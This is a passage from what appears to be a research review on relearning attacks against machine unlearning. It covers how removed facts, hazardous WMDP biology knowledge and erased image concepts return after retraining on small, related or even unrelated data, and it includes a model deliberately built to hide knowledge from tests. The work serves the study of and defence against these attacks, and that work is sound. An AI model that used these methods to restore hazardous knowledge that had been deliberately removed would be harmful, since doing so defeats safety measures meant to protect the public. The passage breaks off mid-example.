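Juan Carlos and Pac-Man have no link like the author's name that connects an author's books, but Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for why retraining on one might still restore the other. They calculated the change in weights that would make a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two changes pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 84%. A model can make "Paris" less likely without losing the fact, by getting worse at handling the word "capital" or at completing sentences of this form, and either change affects Madrid as well. Retraining on one set of facts would repair this shared damage and so restore the others.

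If this is right, retraining should reverse only the part of unlearning that damages a model more broadly. Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and noted when the loss on the retain set first rose by 0.1%. Retraining could undo forgetting that happened after that point, but generally not forgetting that happened before it. They think this explains Deeb and Roger's results, since those models had lost up to 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

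*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives a related account in terms of activations. Texts in the forget set differ from one another mostly along a few directions in activation space, and the researchers found that unlearning mainly shifts activations along these same directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the shift there, but much less of it in other directions. In a simplified model, they derive the share of the shift that returns after $n$ steps of retraining as approximately

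$$1-e^{-c\sigma^2 n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along the direction and $c$ is a positive constant. Along a direction with a tenth of the variance, the same recovery takes ten times as many steps. A short attack may therefore leave these changes nearly intact. The paper also argues that even unlimited retraining on T may not reverse them, because the gradients from different texts tend to cancel out.

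### When retraining recovers nothing

Deeb and Roger wanted to test whether RTT could miss knowledge they knew was still there, so they built a model that hid it. They froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half on the random birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. Because the first half could not change during unlearning, it kept whatever it had learned. The retain set was other random birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general.

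Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%, almost exactly the same as on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep. RTT can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, which makes its earlier failure more informative. The birthdays came back when gradient difference could change only the later layers, but mostly did not when it could change every layer. Gradient difference may really have removed them in the second case.

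That is still not proof because, as Deeb and Roger point out, an unlearning method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that uncovering the facts in T would not uncover those in V. Suppose, for example, that a method shifted every date by its own random number of years and stored those numbers elsewhere in the weights. Retraining on T would correct the dates in T and leave accuracy on V at chance, but someone who found the stored numbers could still calculate every date. A weak attack can also fail where a stronger one would succeed. Deeb and Roger had to search an unusually wide range of training settings when they attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning.

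The design is also hard to apply to skills. To test whether a model has lost the ability to write code, a tester could divide programming exercises into T and V. But training on T would improve the model's score on V even if it had never programmed before, so the improvement could come entirely from new learning. Deeb and Roger excluded skill questions from WMDP-Deduped for this reason. Their results on that dataset therefore concern separate facts about biology and computer security, and do not show whether unlearning can remove the ability to use them.

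## Fine-tuning on public or unrelated text

Retraining a model on some of the removed facts requires part of the forget set, which most people who fine-tune models don't have and may not know exists. A hospital might train an unlearned model on patient leaflets, or a school on arithmetic problems. If removed knowledge returns after training on text that contains none of it, the model cannot have learned it from that text. Such text can still be close to the forget set in subject, and researchers differ over what they call unrelated.

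### Public text on the same subject

Hu and colleagues tested whether general facts about a novel could bring back its exact wording. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized the text, then made it unlearn the excerpt. They used GPT-4 to write the relearn set, which contained general information about Harry Potter, Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger but no text from the excerpt. For the test, they gave the model the first half of 15 80-word passages and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuations with the originals.

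The relearned model scored significantly higher than the unlearned one, especially after GA or NPO. Some of this increase may not come from memory, because a model that goes from writing gibberish to writing ordinary sentences about Ron and Hermione will share more words with the novel even if it has lost the passage. Some continuations reproduced the novel word for word, which is better evidence of memory because the wording can't be worked out from a description of the characters. But the model had memorized the excerpt in a recent round of fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that text learned in pretraining would return as easily.

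For WMDP, Hu and colleagues picked 15 benchmark questions on knowledge the model had unlearned, found related public articles, and had GPT write paragraphs of general background. They made sure these paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. The test had 70 questions, and a language model graded the written answers from 1 to 10.

The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. In the LoRA runs, unlearning lowered the score to 1.67 with GA, 1.09 with gradient difference and 1 with NPO. Relearning raised these scores to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08, recovering 83% to 85% of each loss. Hu and colleagues warn that LoRA makes unlearning especially easy to undo, but changing all the weights also gave little protection. In one such run, relearning raised the score after GA from 1.27 to 6.2.

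These scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The grader rewarded relevant answers, and unlearning had reduced at least some answers to broken text, so a model could gain several points just by writing fluently about the right subject again. The articles were public, but Hu and colleagues had chosen them to match benchmark questions, which a developer fine-tuning for some other purpose would not do.

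### General biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three relearn sets that differed in how closely they related to the removed knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published, a model unlearned with NPO, and a model trained to refuse questions about hazardous biology with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method. They fine-tuned each version on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, the WMDP retain set of general biology papers, or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

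The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, 80% of what DPO had removed and 66% of what NPO had removed. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

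After fine-tuning on those ten examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. The examples are very unlikely to have contained that many answers, because the retain set excludes the papers the benchmark questions were based on and its creators used keywords to filter out related topics.

The NPO and DPO results are harder to interpret because Łucki and colleagues trained and later fine-tuned those two models on multiple-choice questions made from the papers. The original training taught the models to avoid the correct options in questions about hazardous biology. Fine-tuning then rewarded them for choosing the correct options in questions about general biology, which may have directly reversed that habit. The RMU model was trained on the text of the papers, so practice with the question format can't explain its recovery.

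Łucki and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does. They see signs that NPO removes more of it, since it resisted fine-tuning best. NPO also did more damage to the model's general abilities. Before fine-tuning, the NPO model scored 52.1% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% for the RMU model and 58.1% for the original.

### When Wikipedia articles restore nothing

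Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found that unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back. They studied representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. RMU moves the activations for a forget-set text $x$ towards a random vector, while one of their two variants moves them towards

$$h_{\text{ref}}(x)+c\,\lambda$$

which is the original activation plus a scaled vector $\lambda$. This vector is either random or represents a concept such as truthfulness. The other variant removes the part of the activation that lies along $\lambda$.

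Researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on the WMDP forget set, the WMDP retain set or WikiText. A small number of examples from either WMDP set fully restored the removed knowledge. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not restore it, even with 1,000 examples.

This seems to contradict Łucki and colleagues, who say that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples can undo unlearning, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies use the word "unrelated". The ten examples came from the WMDP retain set, which Dang and colleagues classify as relevant to the forget set. Dang and colleagues copied the earlier study's fine-tuning settings and sample sizes, so neither the amount of data nor the strength of the training explains the difference. In both studies, general biology text restored the knowledge.

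Fine-tuning on WikiText may have failed because WikiText was also the retain set during unlearning. Dang and colleagues had trained their models to keep the same activations on Wikipedia text as before, so the models probably still handled it well, and fine-tuning on more of it had little damage to repair. Plain GA doesn't protect any text this way, which may be why unrelated text restored so much accuracy to the collapsed GA models of Xu and colleagues. If this explanation is right, unrelated text that unlearning didn't protect might still work.

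In the same experiments, Dang and colleagues made their models unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, then fine-tuned them on five examples from the cybersecurity forget set. In the variant that adds a random vector, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26.8% to 58.1%, close to the 63.9% measured before unlearning. The fine-tuning examples came from code repositories, which don't teach biology. But the method had added the same vector to the activations for both subjects, so learning to cancel it for one may have canceled it for the other.

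The same five examples restored much less accuracy when the added vector represented a concept. Biology accuracy reached only 34.3% with a vector for truthfulness, 28.1% with one for refusal and 27.6% with one for positive sentiment. A small change in the unlearning method can therefore determine whether a given relearn set works, at least when the set is tiny.

### Grade-school mathematics

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Two versions added ILU, a technique meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Another, IDK-AP, had learned to say it did not know the answer. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

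| Method | WMDP biology, unlearned | WMDP biology, after math | MMLU, unlearned | MMLU, after math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

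Accuracy on the biology questions rose by at least 17 points for five of the six methods and by 5 points for IDK-AP. The RMU model regained 92% of its lost accuracy after fine-tuning on problems unrelated to biology.

Gradient difference had reduced the model's MMLU score to the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on mathematics restored both the MMLU and WMDP scores, which suggests that it repaired the model's general ability to answer questions. The biology knowledge must still have been in the weights, since the math problems did not contain it. But the 54.1% score doesn't show how much of that knowledge was hazardous, because ordinary biology can be enough to answer some WMDP questions.

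The RMU result is hard to reconcile with WikiText's failure on closely related methods, since mathematics is no closer to biology than an encyclopedia is. GSM8K may have worked because it consists of questions with answers, as the test does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes more of the effect to sentence patterns than to topic. However, the two experiments used different models and unlearning methods, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

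### Whether the recovered answers are genuine

The same researcher had two of the models write out their answers to questions on which their choice had changed, to see whether the knowledge behind these multiple-choice answers had returned. The researcher ran the main version of this check after a different attack, which removes a direction from the model's activations without any training.

For the RMU model, the written reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases and contradicted it in 37%. In the other 23%, the model picked the right option but wrote text that did not support it. With ILU added, the figures were 47%, 43% and 10%. A smaller, unblinded check after the math fine-tuning showed a similar pattern.

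The low figures partly reflect damage from unlearning. On questions that the two models got right both before and after the attack, their reasoning supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. Reasoning supported the recovered answers about 63% as often as these stable ones for RMU, and 78% as often for ILU. The original Llama model contradicted itself in only about 7% of its answers. These percentages come from small samples, so the differences between the two models mean little.

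In a more extreme case, the two NPO models gained 17 and 22.5 points in multiple-choice accuracy but wrote incoherent text. Hu and colleagues saw a similar split with RMU. Recovered multiple-choice accuracy can still be evidence that information remains in the weights, but it is much weaker evidence that someone could get useful help from the model.

### Image generators

Experiments with faces and objects avoid this problem, because the recovered knowledge is visible in the output. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on other concepts of the same kind. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another they erased automobiles, ships and birds and trained it on other objects. The table shows how often classifiers recognized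 an erased concept when the researchers asked the model for it.

| Method | Celebrities, erased | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, erased | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
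| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

A model can't learn what one actor looks like from photographs of others, so the celebrity results are strong evidence that the faces had remained in the model after erasure. Some methods, notably SalUn on objects, had not erased much even before the fine-tuning. ESD and EraseDiff are clearer examples of erasure that worked at first and then failed.

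UCE's results barely changed in either task. It edits only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to the image, and it calculates the edit with a formula instead of training the model. MACE also uses formulas but adds some fine-tuning. Its erasure lasted for objects but not for celebrities.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear generator, an erased concept partly returns whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap at all with the directions that unlearning changed. As with the linear networks of the 1980s, the overlap determines how much returns, and that amount can be too small to notice.

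Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found more mixed results. They tested four methods on two concepts, Van Gogh's style and golf balls. They fine-tuned each model in ten stages, from 50 to 500 images, starting with concepts close to the erased one and moving to more distant ones. They counted a concept as revived once two measures had both passed their thresholds, one of which was 30% classifier accuracy.

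The erased concept revived in three of the eight combinations, in one of them after only 50 images. In four others it stayed below the threshold, and in the last the method had never erased it. Some of the models that stayed below the threshold still changed. After erasure with UCE, a classifier recognized Van Gogh's style in 11% of images before fine-tuning and in up to 24% during it, which would have counted as a revival under a 20% threshold. Because the closest concepts came first, the experiment can't show what the most distant ones would have done alone.

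Whether an erased concept returned depended on both the erasure method and the concept. One version of ESD edits the cross-attention layers and another edits the rest of the network. Van Gogh's style returned only in the second version, while golf balls returned in both. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes many of the same weights as the second version, and so reverses its edits more directly. They also think that a style is harder to revive than an object because it spans more layers of the network.

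### Fine-tuning with no wish to undo unlearning

Ordinary fine-tuning usually uses far more than ten examples or 50 images. Someone adapting an unlearned model into a biology tutor might use thousands of general biology texts, and in experiments by Łucki and colleagues, 1,000 were enough to restore everything. That person would probably test the model's tutoring, which might well have improved, but would have no reason to look for the hazardous knowledge.

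People may also encounter the removed material without asking for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that some fine-tuned generators produced an erased object when the prompt named a different one, such as an automobile in response to a prompt for an airplane. This happened with four of the seven methods, including UCE, which had looked the most robust when prompts named the erased concepts. A tester who asks only for the erased concepts would miss these cases.

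Fazel and colleagues measured accidental recovery in systems that people update as a matter of routine. A knowledge-graph embedding stores a list of numbers for every person, place or other entity in a database and uses them to rank which facts are likely to be true. Users keep training it as new facts arrive. Facts in a database often predict one another, so even a never-trained model will begin to rank some deleted facts more highly as it learns related ones. Fazel and colleagues subtract this effect:

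$$\text{Leakage}=(M_u'-M_u)-(M_n'-M_n)$$

$M$ is the mean reciprocal rank of the deleted facts, in which a fact ranked first counts as 1 and a fact ranked fourth as 1/4. The subscripts refer to the unlearned and never-trained models, and the prime marks the value after the update. If the unlearned model's score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the never-trained model's rises from 0.09 to 0.14, the leakage is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

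Two recent unlearning methods leaked on every database and type of embedding that the researchers tested. In one case, a model unlearned with GraphDPO at first ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as a model never trained on them. After the update, both models' scores rose, but the GraphDPO model's rose more, and the difference was about as large as the drop that unlearning had caused.

The deleted facts came back because they shared parameters with other facts. To forget where a person was born, for example, an unlearning method changes the parameters for the person and the city. This also damages true facts about both, and when later training repairs those facts, it restores the birthplace too. Fazel and colleagues point to similar failures in language and vision models, including image classifiers that can recover forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning only on the retain set, the data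 they were not asked to forget.

A developer therefore can't use a test at release to determine what the model will know after someone else has trained it. The model needs to be tested after each round of fine-tuning, ideally with written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. A company that hosts the model can do this and repeat the unlearning if necessary. It can also filter requests about the removed subject, which Hu and colleagues think might stop their attack because filtering doesn't depend on the weights. Someone who downloads the model and trains it themselves is harder to protect, because repeating the unlearning requires the forget set, which the original developer has good reason not to publish when the removed knowledge is hazardous.

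## Experiments on which features of the text bring knowledge back

Fine-tuning on school mathematics restored knowledge of biology in one experiment, while fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not in another. Closeness to the removed subject therefore doesn't fully explain which harmless texts undo unlearning. Some researchers still consider topic the main factor, and others think the form of the sentences matters more. The answer matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because they can screen customers' data for forbidden topics much more easily than for sentence patterns.

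### Two names that often appear together

In the simplest experiment, Hu and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on lists of names that stopped at "Anthony", which could bring back "Mark", the name that had followed it before unlearning. They tested the model on 100 prompts, each a random sequence of common names ending in "Anthony". The unlearned model never produced the pair "Anthony Mark", and neither did a copy of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned only on the relearn set. The table shows how recovery grew during relearning, depending on how often the pair had appeared in the original lists.

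| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had raised the model's loss on both names. During retraining, the loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony", although only "Anthony" was in the relearn set. Hu and colleagues explain that common unlearning methods make each token less likely but don't remove the associations between tokens. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* cites the same trend in its account of benign relearning. The experiment is good evidence that relearning one item also restores items strongly linked to it, though it involved only one pair. The scores when the pair appeared only once are harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned to produce the pair after an unfamiliar sequence of names.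 The 0% could therefore reflect weak learning instead of thorough forgetting.

Hu and colleagues then varied the relearn text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 100% of tests, and lists of English women's names restored it in 20%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9%, no better than gibberish. They conclude that relearning works better when the text is closer to the forget set. But the most successful text resembled the forget set in language, form and content, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. The lists of women's names had the same form as the original lists but contained neither name, and they still worked better than Japanese text that contained one of them.

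A similar comparison on WMDP gives stronger evidence that the topic of the text matters. After GA, the model scored 24.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on background text raised the score to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German. Gibberish raised it only to 25.1%. The German text worked almost as well as the English, even though German shares few words with the English questions apart from technical terms and names. However, both texts were explanatory prose, so they may have shared some features of style.

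### Relearn sets ranked by topic

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested the role of topic more systematically with BLUR, a benchmark that includes relearn sets of high, medium and low relevance. For Harry Potter, the highly relevant text is about Harry, and the medium text is about wizards and magic in general. For WMDP, the highly relevant text is the public background text from the earlier experiment, and the medium text is general college biology. For RWKU, which tests knowledge about 200 famous people, the highly relevant text is about films and celebrities, and the medium text is about car brands. The low-relevance set was always 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, a Latin-like placeholder text. They left TOFU out of the relearning test because its invented facts made it hard to rank other texts by relevance.

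The table shows the average ROUGE-L recall between each model's answers and those of the original model. A higher score means more of the original wording returned.

| Test and method | Unlearned | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GA | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
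| WMDP, GA | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| RWKU, GA | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

The highly relevant text produced the best score in eight of the nine rows, and filler produced the worst of the three relearning scores in every row. Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that recovery seems to depend on how relevant the text is. They also write that relearning improved every score, but on RWKU the filler text lowered all three scores.

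The RWKU results don't fit well with an explanation based on topic. Text about car brands has little to do with famous people, yet it restored nearly as much knowledge as text about films and celebrities, and slightly more after NPO. In the Harry Potter test, the highly relevant text gives Harry's date of birth, which answers one of the 200 test questions. One leaked answer can't explain such a large gain, but a text about Harry is likely to contain or hint at others.

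### Giving every text the same number of steps

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute BLUR's conclusion. BLUR trains for one pass through each relearn set, but the sets differ in size, so the model takes more gradient steps on larger sets. More recovery may simply reflect more training. Scores also rise and fall during relearning. For NPO on WMDP, for example, the medium-relevance text was ahead of the highly relevant text after two steps but behind by the end of the pass.

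In their own version of the test, Yoon and colleagues trained on every relearn set for the same number of steps, measured ROUGE-L after each step and reported the highest score. Most of the advantage of topical text then disappeared. In many cases, text of medium relevance did nearly as well as highly relevant text, and in the Harry Potter test even filler matched both.

This is a serious objection to BLUR's ranking, although unequal training doesn't explain all of it. In the WMDP example, the high and medium sets received the same number of steps, so the difference between them must come from the choice of when to measure. Reporting the best step makes sense if an attacker can test the model throughout training, but it also favors results that peak briefly by chance.

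The new result supports the conclusion that BLUR had not shown topic to be the main factor. It doesn't show that lorem ipsum restored facts about Harry Potter, because a return to fluent writing can by itself raise ROUGE-L.

### Same author or same question

Yoon and colleagues used TOFU to compare the effects of topic and sentence form. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all of TOFU's 200 invented authors, then made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth, or similar details, and asked for the full name. One relearn set contained every other kind of question about the same ten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other set asked for full names in the same way as the test, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

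The researchers measured similarity of form by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If $d(s_1,s_2)$ is this distance and $|s|$ is the length of a string, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Changing "born in Kuwait" to "born in Taipei" takes six edits, and each phrase has 14 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 6/14, or 0.57. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the same-author questions and 0.45 for the same-form questions.

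An answer counted as recovered only if it included the author's exact full name. In one set of runs, the same-author questions restored no names at any of the four points measured, while the same-form questions restored 20% after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. A model that had never seen the ten authors gave none of their names after training on either type of question. Same-form questions also worked better than same-author questions after unlearning with GA, NPO and SCRUB, whether the researchers used LoRA or changed all the weights during unlearning.

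The contrast is large, but each ten-point change corresponds to a single author. After 35 steps, exact matching counted seven of the ten names as recovered, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, counted all ten.

Besides topic and form, the two relearn sets differ in the direction of their questions. The same-author questions name the author and ask for a fact, while the same-form questions, like the test, give facts and ask for the name. A model can improve in one direction without improving in the other. Yoon and colleagues couldn't easily correct this, because a question that asked for one of the ten names would have put the answer in the relearn set. The same-form questions also overlap with the test in topic, since they too are about invented authors and where they were born. The experiment shows that practice in naming other authors can restore the ten names, and that training on other facts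 about the same ten authors did not, but it doesn't show that topic is unimportant in general.

In the experiment on book titles by Hu and colleagues, retraining on questions about one book by an author did bring back knowledge of other books by that author. The relearn set and the test matched more closely in topic and form because both covered the same author's books.

Edit distance is also a crude measure of sentence form. A 50-character question and a 150-character sentence can't have a similarity above 0.33, because turning the question into the sentence means adding at least 100 characters. Yoon and colleagues got the same ordering on TOFU with two measures based on grammar, which makes that result more convincing. They also use edit distance to explain the BLUR results, but in the Harry Potter test the similarities were 0.189 for highly relevant text, 0.177 for medium-relevance text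 and 0.182 for filler. Differences this small are weak evidence that sentence form determined recovery.

### How shared sentence patterns could restore a name

Yoon and colleagues next compared the gradients from the two relearn sets with the gradient from the test questions. Suppose a model takes one small training step on a relearn set whose average gradient is $g_R$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, its loss on the test questions changes by approximately

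$$\Delta L_T\approx-\eta\,g_R\cdot g_T$$

where $g_T$ is the gradient of that loss. The more the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the step helps, much like the overlap between inputs in linear networks. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses the same approximation to predict how unlearning one set of data affects another, but only to compare the effects of a single step. It doesn't describe a whole training run.

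*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete reason why the relearn text matters. The gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the weight's input, so fine-tuning can't change a weight whose input stays at zero on the relearn text. Relearn text can therefore undo more of what unlearning changed if it activates more of the inputs that the forgotten answers activate.

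On TOFU, gradients from same-form questions were much closer in direction to the test-question gradients than gradients from same-author questions were. This fits the recovery results but doesn't show that the gradients are similar for the names themselves. The original answer about Al-Kuwaiti has 19 words before his three-word name, so its average gradient could match that of another answer mainly because both begin with the same kind of sentence.

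The researchers therefore measured the loss separately on the wording that answers have in common, which they call the template, and on the names:

$$\text{Loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the method suppressed the templates more than the names. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) points to a related weakness. Many unlearning methods apply the same pressure to every token, including articles and punctuation, although only a few tokens carry the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

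A language model writes one token after another, so losing the template can be enough to hide the name. If $q$ is the question, $t$ the template and $n$ the name, the probability of the full answer is

$$P(t,n\mid q)=P(t\mid q)\,P(n\mid q,t)$$

Suppose a model produces the template of an answer with probability 0.9 and, given the template, fills in the name with probability 0.9, so that it gives the full answer 81% of the time. If unlearning cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the answer less than 0.1% of the time. Training on answers about other authors can then restore the template, and the model will usually fill in the name again.

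Yoon and colleagues tested this by giving the unlearned model the opening words of the answer, up to where the name should begin. The model then produced about 90% of the names without any relearning. This is their strongest evidence, because it shows directly that unlearning had left most of the names intact in the model. It also means that relearning in this case needed to do little more than get the model to start its answer in the usual way.

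The name-list experiment can't have worked in quite the same way. Its prompts already ended in "Anthony", yet the unlearned model still failed to produce "Mark". Unlearning had weakened the link between the two names, and retraining restored it. In both experiments, the model recovered the answer through the words before it, but only in the TOFU test was supplying those words enough to bring the answer back.

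Other evidence suggests that unlearning affects how models handle a particular form of question. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) left out different parts of its unlearning data in turn. Leaving out the questions designed around syntax did the most damage to the answers the model was supposed to keep, but didn't change its accuracy on the forgotten material.

### Paraphrasing the forget set

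If unlearning suppresses a repeated sentence pattern, varying the pattern should make it suppress the names instead. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in the forget set, but not the answers. One reworded question began with "Someone born in Kuwait City" and another with the date of birth. They discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. This method, which they call syntactic diversification, reduced the average similarity between the same-form relearn questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22.

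After 50 steps of GA on the reworded questions, the same-form relearn set restored none of the names. The loss ratio settled near 1, so unlearning was now suppressing templates and names about equally. Supplying the opening words of the answer restored 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none at later checkpoints. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B gave nearly the same protection as those from GPT-4o, a much larger model.

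The relearning test probably makes the method look more effective than it is, because the relearn questions followed the original pattern and the new forget set didn't. A fairer attack would ask about other authors in the same varied styles as the new forget set. The test that supplies the opening words doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the names had become harder to recover.

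Diversification also needed fewer unlearning steps, which reduced the damage to other knowledge. The diversified model's ROUGE score on the retain set was 0.41, compared with 0.10 for ordinary GA. But Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had seen any of the invented authors, so the diversified model had apparently lost most of what it knew about the authors it was supposed to remember. Its scores on real authors and world facts fell less. GA doesn't protect the retain set, so it is unclear whether paraphrasing would work as well with a method that does.

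Rewording the forget set may not be enough to remove knowledge learned in pretraining. *RepSelect* (2026) tested unlearning of WMDP biology with paraphrased facts, and only its proposed method achieved meaningful unlearning within a fixed limit on damage to the model's other abilities.

### Text without a question template

TOFU is unusually favorable to an explanation based on sentence form, because GPT-4 wrote many of its questions and answers to the same pattern. Chen and colleagues confirm that text about other TOFU authors can restore forgotten answers. They tested more than names, using extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest exactly. In Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning on the retain set raised this score from 0.105 to 0.412 after RMU and from 0.086 to 0.284 after GA. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors stayed at about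 0.06. But the retain set shares both TOFU's subject matter and its style, so we can't tell from this result which of them was responsible.

They also fine-tuned on a paraphrased forget set, which contains the answers in different words. For the model unlearned with NPO, the score barely changed, from 0.085 to 0.084. The original forget set raised it only to 0.093, so the comparison is weak evidence that wording matters more than content. Each experiment made one pass through the data, so small sets received few training steps. Yoon and colleagues found the same problem in BLUR.

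To test a subject other than invented authors, Yoon and colleagues used GA to make Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter, then asked it ten trivia questions of similar form. Fine-tuning on text about Harry restored little, although the text contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Fine-tuning on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as a question about Frodo Baggins's birthday, had a strong effect and sometimes raised the score above that of the original model.

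As in the tests on historical dates, a score above the original model's suggests that part of the gain came from practice with the question format. The relearn set also made some answers easier to guess. For example, it described the message of *The Lord of the Rings* as the power of friendship and perseverance against darkness, which would also be a reasonable answer to a question about Harry Potter.

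Yoon and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary prose, using a passage from the WMDP forget set about enzymes involved in regulating blood pressure. They made one relearn set by replacing the passage's key words with unrelated ones, such as "caravans" and "kayaks". A second set matched the form of the test questions but used nonsense from other subjects. Fine-tuning on the altered passage restored almost all of the lost performance, while the nonsense questions had a much weaker effect.

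Similarity to the unlearned text therefore mattered more here than similarity to the test. The researchers describe the altered passage as detached from the original topic, but it still named one of the enzymes and kept much of the surrounding description. The model gave correct answers after training on sentences that contained false ones, which is good evidence that the knowledge had survived. But because the altered passage resembled the original in both topic and form, the experiment is poor evidence that sentence form alone brought the knowledge back.

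Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that fine-tuning image classifiers on only the retain set could raise accuracy on forgotten images from around 50% to nearly 100%, which sentence patterns can't explain. Gradient overlap could explain both this and the results on text, since images can share visual features just as answers can share a template. If so, topic and sentence form are both indirect signs of how much two sets of data depend on the same weights. Form is probably the better guide for TOFU's repetitive questions, while the results with German text on WMDP suggest that topic still matters for prose. An experiment that varied topic and form independently, using knowledge from pretraining, would show more clearly how much each contributes.

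## Comparisons with models that never saw the data

The most direct baseline for relearning speed is a model that never saw the forget set. Giving it the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model shows how much of the unlearned model's gain comes from the relearn set and general ability.

### Savings with a second model

Let $T_u$ be the number of steps the unlearned model needs to reach a chosen score, and $T_n$ the number the never-trained model needs under identical training. Savings are then

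$$S=1-\frac{T_u}{T_n}$$

This is Ebbinghaus's formula, except that a second model now supplies the effort of learning the material for the first time.

Suppose both models take a four-choice test and would reach 80% after long training. The never-trained model starts at chance, 25%. The unlearned model starts at 10%, because unlearning taught it to avoid the correct options. Their scores in percent follow these invented curves:

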